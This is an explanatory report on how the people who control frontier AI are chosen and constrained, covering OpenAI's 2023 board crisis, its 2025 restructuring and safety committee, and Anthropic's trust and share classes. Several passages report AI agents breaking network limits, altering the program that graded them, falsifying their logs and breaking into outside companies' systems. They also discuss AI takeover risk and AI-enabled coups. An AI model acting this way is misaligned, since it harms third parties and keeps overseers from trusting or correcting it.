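# Selecting and Constraining the People Who Control Frontier AI Systems

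## Who controls a frontier AI system and what they can decide

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. In late 2026, only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The company first trains a model on large numbers of computer chips for weeks or months, until it can write, program and carry out tasks. The company then tests the model, adds instructions and safeguards, and usually sells access to it over the internet. People make choices at each of these steps, and some of them can overrule others. In this report, a controller is someone who can make or veto decisions about how a company trains, releases or uses a frontier AI system.

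Societies have argued for centuries over how to choose people for powerful offices, how long they should serve and who may remove them. The same questions about AI are more recent. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on the institutions around frontier AI, that most of the debate so far has been about the AI systems and much less about the people who control them.

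### The decisions

Six decisions matter most.

- Whether to train a model, and whether to stop partway. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI found that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Kahn (2026) put the pause at two weeks.
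- When to release it. Usually this is the executives' call. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety policy, describes an exception: if the company goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk that already exists, the board and a separate trust must both give their approval.
- Who gets access. This can be the public, paying businesses, a short list of vetted customers, or only the company's own staff.
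- What instructions and values the model gets. Microsoft, for example, published a draft code in September 2026 under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown.
- What safeguards apply, such as filters, monitoring and security. Altman has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected him to make that choice.
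- Which governments may use the model, and for what. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge defence and intelligence systems the least likely to have a public record and the most likely to do irreversible harm.

The decision to release a system gets the most attention because outsiders can see it, but it comes after what may be hundreds of others, including which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. By the time a release date reaches the board, those earlier decisions may have settled whether the system will be released. Engineers and middle managers make many of them, but senior leaders set the budgets and deadlines they work under.

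### The people

The chief executive runs the company from day to day. The board of directors can hire and dismiss the chief executive. At some companies, outside trustees choose some of the directors. Controlling shareholders also elect boards, and at several technology companies a founder holds most of the votes without owning most of the company. Government officials are the last group with control over frontier AI systems.

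One person can hold more than one of these positions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, lists Dario Amodei as chief executive, co-founder and director, and Daniela Amodei as president, co-founder and chair of the board. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company jointly owned by the seven co-founders is to receive one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the same document that the founders will largely run the company, even though the trustees formally control the board.

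Officials have a less orderly influence. In Austin's account, President Trump threatened the AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. In late September 2026, he gathered their leaders to sign a voluntary safety accord. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, attended the signing and the next morning announced an investigation into several signatories. None of these actions gave an official the legal right to set a training schedule, but an executive planning a pause would have to take them into account.

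### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right to make a decision, while effective control is the ability to get it carried out. A hypothetical example shows how someone can have one without the other.

A company's trustees can have formal control of a frontier AI system while its chief executive has effective control. Suppose a company's charter lets five trustees forbid any release. On a Friday, the chief executive tells them that a new model will go live on Monday. They ask for the safety tests, receive 900 pages on Saturday, and vote on Sunday to delay the release by a month. The model goes live on Monday anyway, because the engineers who run the servers report to the chief executive, who has told them that the vote was advisory. A court would need weeks to rule otherwise. By then, thousands of businesses depend on the model, and the trustees let the matter drop.

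Rosenbacke and colleagues build this point into their definition of control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to use that capacity. Control in this sense requires information, authority, independence and time. The invented trustees had authority and independence but too little information and almost no time. Something similar happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman and he returned within days.

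Effective control over a company does not guarantee control over its AI system. An executive with full legal and practical power over the company may still be unable to monitor the system or shut it down if the technical means are lacking.

### Choosing people and constraining them

Anyone who wants these powers in good hands has two problems, and they call for different remedies.

The problem of selection is that before an appointment, nobody can see the traits that matter most, such as how a candidate will behave when a rival is ahead or whether she passes on bad news. Economists call the result adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people keenest to buy a policy tend to be the most likely to claim. An office with enormous power may likewise appeal most to people who want enormous power.

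After someone is appointed, the problem is how to constrain their conduct. A person who knows that others cannot watch closely, or that somebody else will bear the loss, has less reason to take care. Economists call this moral hazard, another term from insurance, where a driver with full cover may park in riskier places.

Both ideas belong to principal–agent theory, which studies what goes wrong when one party acts for another but knows more and has slightly different goals. (An "agent" here is a person or organisation, not software.) Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that these relationships are nested in frontier AI, with the public relying on governments, governments on companies, and boards on executives. Each additional relationship creates another opportunity for the better-informed party to pursue its own goals.

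Protecting leaders from outside pressure can also make them harder to restrain. A guaranteed ten-year term lets a careful leader resist pressure to hurry, but it also lets a reckless leader ignore everyone else. Whether the guarantee is a good idea therefore depends on how well the leader was selected.

Neither remedy removes the danger of competition between developers, because wiser and better supervised leaders would still face rivals they cannot slow. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* describes chief executives who call the technology potentially catastrophic but still compete to build it. The limits that Amodei has proposed depend on the whole industry acting together.

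### Three kinds of rule

Qualifications determine who may take a post. They can cover expertise, honesty, financial interests and past employers, and an outside body must often approve the candidate.

Tenure rules set how long a person serves, whether they can serve a second term, and what grounds justify ending a term early.

Accountability rules determine to whom an office-holder must explain decisions and what can happen if the explanation is poor. A duty to explain creates what scholars of public accountability call answerability. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this falls short of accountability unless it can lead to a correction or a penalty. A mandate, meaning a stated goal that the office-holder must pursue, helps by giving those who judge the office-holder a standard to apply.

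Qualifications mainly affect selection, accountability mainly affects constraint, and tenure affects both. A short term lets the appointers undo a mistake early, but the hope of a second term gives the office-holder a reason to please whoever grants it.

### Why individuals may matter more here than in most companies

Plenty of powerful people run large companies, and few outsiders worry much about how a supermarket chain picks its chief executive. The argument that AI is different goes roughly like this:

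1. A few people make the main decisions about frontier AI systems.
2. If they decide badly, much of the harm may fall on outsiders, who had no part in choosing them and cannot remove them.
3. Leaders normally depend on staff, who can refuse. AI labour can replace the staff who would have refused.
4. So the qualities of these few people, and the rules that bind them, affect the outcome more than they would at most companies.

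The first premise is weak on its own, because a few people make the main decisions at any large company. The small number of frontier AI companies makes it stronger. Austin complains that "a handful of executives and officials" settle high-stakes questions in private meetings. But Rosenbacke and colleagues note that no organisation controls the whole chain from computing power through the model to the application and its users. A hospital, for example, decides for itself how far to trust a model's diagnosis. The premise seems right for training and release, but weaker for how the models are used.

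The second premise has a recent example. Between May and July 2026, the OpenAI agents bypassed network restrictions, altered the program that graded them, falsified their own activity logs and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. These break-ins fell far short of catastrophe, but third parties bore the losses. Banks and chemical plants can also harm outsiders. On this premise, AI companies resemble banks, and most countries do not leave the choice of a bank's managers entirely to its shareholders.

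The third premise would set AI apart. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) works through the extreme case, the seizure of a state. Anyone attempting this has always needed many people to help, including soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to keep the offices running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. A leader whose AI systems can do that work needs far fewer people to agree. The same can happen on a smaller scale inside a company. An executive who wants to skip a safety test has to find engineers willing to skip it, and any of them may argue, resign or contact a journalist.

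Umoh uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms to describe the choice such employees face between "voice" (staying and objecting) and "exit" (leaving). AI researchers used both in 2026. Some at OpenAI signed a petition to slow the pace of development, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. But a resignation hurts a company only to the extent that it needs the person who resigns.

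Claude has replaced people in writing most of Anthropic's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of newly merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026. By September it had passed 90%, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the company's amended share-sale documents.

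Writing code is different from deciding what to build, though, and humans still direct the development. A closer measure is the share of research and development that Claude leads, meaning that it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while people supervise. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that this share rose from zero in February to 26% in August, when about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at the company. Neither figure measures how many people a leader must persuade before a decision takes effect, which matters most for the argument. The trend is clear enough, but it is hard to say how much of this check on leaders remains.

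AI workers can also refuse orders, and a model might turn down one that a nervous engineer would have carried out. Whether it does depends on its training, so the person who sets a model's values also determines how often AI workers refuse. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues worry about systems that a developer has trained, openly or in secret, to serve one leader.

### Rules or character

Some people accept all of this but conclude that safety should never rest on anyone's character, because nobody can inspect character in advance, it may not survive pressure, and even an admirable founder will eventually have a successor. Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarising Montesquieu and Madison on the separation of powers, write that "Good intentions stop nothing." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, made a related point about temporary slowdowns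 at the AI companies, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Even when fixed rules limit what people can decide, somebody has to apply them. Under a policy against releasing dangerous models, a person must still judge whether a particular model is dangerous, probably with a launch date approaching. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who favour fixed rules, concede that a rule moves discretion to whoever defines, measures and verifies the condition that triggers it. Adding a supervisor helps, but someone must then choose the supervisor, and as they put it, "There is no last checker, only the next one". They cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years. It never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

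The objection does refute the view that a company is safe because its present leader is trustworthy. Selection still matters, though, because trustees, inspectors and judges have characters too. Rules can make the outcome depend less on any one person by ensuring that a bad decision goes through only if several people fail, and by having different bodies appoint and pay them. Such rules change very little if a founder picks all of these people.

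## OpenAI: the dismissal of 2023 and the settlement of 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept legal control of the whole organisation and gave investors no seat. The board's members chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's consent. They dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned to the job five days later.

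### Five days in November

Six people sat on the board. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at the company. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University. When OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment, Brockman praised her thinking about AI's long-term risks. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023 and the board had not filled their seats, so four votes made a majority.

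Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner supplied those votes. On the Friday they told Altman over a video call that he was fired. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. In their public statement they gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and had made it harder for directors to do their work, but no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news minutes before the public did.

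The board first put Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, in charge. On Sunday, after talks about Altman's return broke down, it replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

In a letter published on Monday, the staff threatened to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

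Late on Tuesday the directors gave in and agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive under a new board. D'Angelo kept his seat and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The other three directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, Sutskever, McCauley and Toner, left the board.

The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but effective control belonged to whoever could keep the researchers at work. Microsoft's offer to hire them meant that they could leave together and lose very little. Staff can restrain a leader by refusing to work for him, but here their threat to leave protected Altman from the board that was supposed to restrain him. It is hard to tell how much of this was loyalty, because employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about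 $86 billion, and they would have lost the proceeds if the deal had collapsed.

A better-prepared board might have removed Altman for good, or it might only have taken longer to fail. The directors who dismissed him gave staff no evidence, had not sounded out OpenAI's largest investor and had no lasting successor ready.

### Whether Altman had been candid

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed former directors and executives, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".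 They also faulted the directors for rushing, for warning nobody and for giving Altman no chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board when the summary was published.

That finding comes close to the standard of removal for cause, which allows an office-holder to be removed only on listed grounds such as misconduct. OpenAI's directors had never been bound by such a rule and could dismiss a chief executive because they no longer believed him. The published summary does not settle whether their distrust was justified, and OpenAI did not release the full report.

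Toner gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied that the review had found that safety concerns were not the cause of the dismissal.

More evidence came from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and others had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. In a sworn deposition for the case in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He had kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the problem disappear.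 He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obvious friends of Altman's. The memo is detailed, but much of its material came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked all of it with the people concerned.

Altman has publicly admitted that he handled the conflict badly. In 2024 he apologised for how he had dealt with a director he believed was harming the company. In a January 2025 essay he called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included".

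*Musk v. Altman* went to trial in April and May 2026. The jury decided that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the verdict does not establish whether anyone was candid.

### The bargain with two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its business from its nonprofit. A public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, would run all of OpenAI's operations, and the nonprofit would fund health, education and science. Two state attorneys general could obstruct the plan. Rob Bonta of California supervises charities that hold assets in the state, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies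 OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new company, OpenAI Group. OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025, and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). In a statement the next day, Bonta presented the concessions as a guarantee that safety would have priority (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

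Several clauses determine who holds office and whom they serve.

Only the Foundation's board can appoint directors of the company, and it can also remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of legal and AI policy advocates, reports that shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%, according to Fortune (2026). If votes follow those stakes, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about nine-tenths of the other shareholders' votes. That is a high threshold, but investors could reach it if a director worried them enough.

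On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily have to balance the two, and the company's directors must still do so on other subjects. Not For Private Gain criticizes the stricter duty for not covering lobbying. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company counts as "safety and security".

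The mission is also a vague mandate. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, points out that leading AI companies all profess to benefit humanity, and a goal that loose gives a court or an attorney general little to measure a decision against. Fortune found that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine tax filings, and that the latest version no longer mentioned safety. But the duty is to the mission as stated in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, so the new wording on the tax form does not change the legal test.

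The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require changes up to and including "halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security matters. Neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution listing the committee's powers is public.

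The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and may not be a director of the company. The chair can attend all the company's board and committee meetings and must receive whatever the company's directors regularly receive. The current chair is Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The rule marks a change from the summer of 2024, when OpenAI announced that Kolter would join a committee that included Altman. Altman left it that September.

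**A second director outside the company.** Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to serve on the Foundation's board alone.

Anyone who sits on both boards must take annual training on the duties they owe to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training, so a company employee helps teach directors when to put the mission ahead of the company.

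The memorandum contains nothing on how long Foundation directors serve, who may remove them, or whether anyone outside must approve a candidate. The Foundation's board still chooses its own successors, as the board of 2023 did. None of the clauses address the staff's threat to leave, which defeated that board and could recur if the Foundation's directors dismissed a chief executive.

Delaware's terms are almost the same, including the mission-only duty, the power to halt releases and the rule about the chair. They differ most clearly in their wording on the second director. California requires that "at least one current [nonprofit] director" besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware requires two directors, counting the chair, who are not on the company's board. On a strict reading, California's wording might have required someone already on both boards in October 2025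 to leave the company's board, while Delaware's clearly allowed a new director to fill the position. Only California requires OpenAI to give notice before moving a headquarters out of the state.

### Who takes the ordinary decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging when a model is safe enough to release, gives the decision to release a model to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The committee does not normally make that decision.

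OpenAI staff first test a new model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints, then judges whether the model has crossed a "High" or "Critical" threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate, and makes a recommendation. The leadership decides whether to follow it and may accept any remaining risk. The committee can ask for information and overrule the leadership's decision.

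The person with the strongest commercial reasons to release a model therefore decides first, advised by people he or his deputies chose. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, writes that the committee has the final word on releases. That fairly describes its legal power, but in practice a part-time committee has to notice a problem and object before a launch that full-time managers have already prepared.

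The company also interprets its own rules. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused it of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for a model with high cyber capability. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only if a model could also operate independently over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A release rule is a weaker restraint if the company that wrote it can settle its meaning after an objection. No public record shows whether the committee took a view on this dispute.

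Astra was a harder test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, identified it as the first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of OpenAI's first year under the settlement, objects that the framework was supposed to set standards for such a model before one existed. OpenAI had last revised the framework in April 2025, so it was devising safeguards as it went. In August it had slowed Astra's training and promised to update the framework and add new safeguards. It released Astra in early September, and the committee apparently did not veto the release.

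In May 2026 OpenAI also published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law. California can fine the company for violating that framework. The broader Preparedness Framework, which also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, has much less legal force.

### The committee's first year

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. He said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said the committee's requests for more data before its final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback.

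This sworn, first-hand testimony rules out the idea that the committee exists only on paper. But Kolter's account, as Not For Private Gain reports it, omits which models the committee held back, for how long and why. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. A refusal that kept the company from launching ahead of a competitor would be much stronger evidence of the committee's power.

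Choices that people at OpenAI made before the Hugging Face breach, which the company disclosed in July 2026, raise doubts about the committee's oversight. Not For Private Gain compiled the dates from OpenAI's own disclosures. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". After a server crash on 4 July, the company made a repair, and on 7 July it resumed the evaluations. The automated monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

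OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but the company has not disclosed what the committee knew before the breach. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September, and according to Сизов, OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's views.

The harm came from models that OpenAI had not released. The committee's formal remit covers development as well as deployment, so it could have demanded stricter testing in June. But its known interventions all concern models being prepared for release. A veto at launch does not protect against an accident during testing. To guard against one, the committee needs someone inside the company who will contact it on the day engineers decide an evaluation can continue.

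The Foundation may have no staff to help it oversee the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any, although the Foundation has hired people to give away its money. By September 2026 it also had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He said that the company does AI research "and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body that can stop the company's products, but he was answering a question about research, so it would be unfair to read it as a denial of the oversight role.

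The Foundation would be partly responsible for any shortage of staff. Under the memorandum, the company must supply, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides the amount if they disagree. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company has since let outside evaluators work inside it, but they cannot replace staff who answer to the committee.

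The settlement was also meant to let the public judge all this. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. None had appeared by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain published its review, and there was still no sign of one in early December, more than thirteen months after the restructuring. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI may be able to argue that it is not late.

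### Nine people on both boards

According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners, nine of the Foundation's eleven board members also sit on the company's board. When the Foundation votes on removing a company director, most of the voters are therefore deciding about themselves and their colleagues. Not For Private Gain think that even conscientious directors would find it hard to keep in mind which organisation they are serving at each meeting, and that if the nine became loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove company directors would mean nothing.

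Nine directors in eleven is a large overlap, though there is a case for some overlap. Directors who sit on both boards know the business, and a Foundation board full of outsiders might repeat the mistakes of 2023, when directors misjudged how staff and investors would react.

Outside interests add to the problem. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers to feature on OpenAI's website. Taylor is chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI partner. *OpenAI Report Card* cites court documents showing that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the settlement. It also puts Altman's stakes in about nine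 companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. A bank supervisor would want to know about such interests before approving a director, though they do not prove that anyone made a bad decision.

The Foundation has a financial interest of its own. Besides its 26% stake, it has a right to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain worries that this rewards speed and could bias the committee's judgement about releases. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, told the news site CalMatters that he hoped for a truly independent body, without "any pull toward profits". Such a body would need its own funding. The Economic Security Project reports that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian nonprofits, has asked Bonta to assess whether the current arrangement protects against conflicts of interest.

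### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. Until 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he helped develop a standard method of training models from human feedback. He then founded a research nonprofit and became a technical adviser at the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he now recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

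He was the second director to serve only the Foundation, and he joined about seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company harshly elsewhere, says the appointment met the requirement. It also raises the suspicion that the appointment was a public relations move, because it was announced during an uproar over safety. The Foundation linked the appointment to the attorneys general's commitments and wrote that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

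Christiano seems to fit that description. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His rough personal estimate of that risk was 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He added that joining was not an endorsement, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), by November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10%, and said of AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now".

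OpenAI would probably not have picked him if it had wanted a quiet committee. But he has one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI has not stopped the work he objects to. His appointment improves the committee's expertise and probably its willingness to ask awkward questions. It does little to change the balance between the two boards, because no one who already sat on both has given up a seat.

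### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face breach. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. To support his warning about the risk, Bonta quotes a sentence that also appears in the statement by Christiano, a director of the Foundation.

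OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, and said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has yet to test the allegations.

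In the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to give Bonta's office quarterly meetings with its senior staff and timely information about its operations. Yet Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If he is right, the state's contractual right to information has still not given it a clear view of the company, a year after OpenAI agreed to it.

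Bonta is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and has not accused OpenAI of breaching the memorandum. He wants a court to order changes to the company's operations, penalties of $2,500 per violation, and the surrender of any profits from the conduct. These remedies would apply to the two organisations and leave every director and executive in place. Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general could also act against the Foundation's directors for failing in their duties, for example by keeping company directors who undermine the mission or by allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. To prove the second, he would need to know what the committee was told and what it decided, which OpenAI has not published.

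## Anthropic: a trust that appoints most of the directors

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects and removes four of its seven directors. The trust has five seats for people who own no Anthropic shares and are independent of the company's management. These trustees are separate from the board, whereas at OpenAI most of the people who can dismiss the company's directors are directors themselves. But Anthropic's seven co-founders have a majority of the votes on almost everything else that shareholders decide, so it is not obvious whether they or the trust would win a serious disagreement.

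### How the trust works

An ordinary trust holds property for named people, who can sue the trustees for neglecting their interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows, so its trustees serve a goal instead. That goal, which matches the one in Anthropic's charter, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This mandate is about as loose as OpenAI's.

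The trust's power comes from a single share, called Class T, which pays nothing and carries no vote on general shareholder business but lets the trust elect and remove a fixed number of directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, explained that the trust would start with one director out of five and gain a majority as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus for the company's share sale.

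Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. The trustees in office choose new ones by majority vote. They must first notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board, and the 2023 terms also required them to consult the directors and the chief executive. Morley and colleagues describe the short term as a way to subject trustees to regular review by their peers. It also means that three trustees who dislike a fourth can get rid of her within a year. A judge with so little job security would struggle to claim independence, although the threat to a trustee comes from fellow trustees, not the company.

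The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also warn the trust before it takes certain steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post based on the charter in force in October 2026, gives two examples, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The warning gives the trustees no veto, so they would have to persuade or replace their directors to stop such a step. An earlier charter required only five calendar days' warning before a transfer of half the votes, which left little time to find and elect a new director.

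If the trustees neglect the trust's purpose, the company can sue to enforce it, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The trust is supposed to restrain both the company and its shareholders, and neither represents the public. At OpenAI, by contrast, two attorneys general can question the Foundation on the public's behalf.

### The share classes

Anthropic went public in November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. The new charter has five classes of share.

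| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
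| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

This is an elaborate version of dual-class shares, in which insiders' shares carry more votes than the public's. The founders' single share keeps its 50.1% however much new stock Anthropic issues. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's, and the share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, but this would not reduce the special share's votes.

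In practice, the founders pick the three directors whom the trust does not choose, because those seats are decided by the general vote. Before the share sale, ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and a class of investors elected Yasmin Razavi. Now the founders can also decide who takes Razavi's seat.

The trust also loses its four-to-three majority when one of its seats is empty. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis) and three others. Under the charter at the time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months, then,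 he had the deciding vote if the board split evenly, though the trustees could have ended this by filling the seat.

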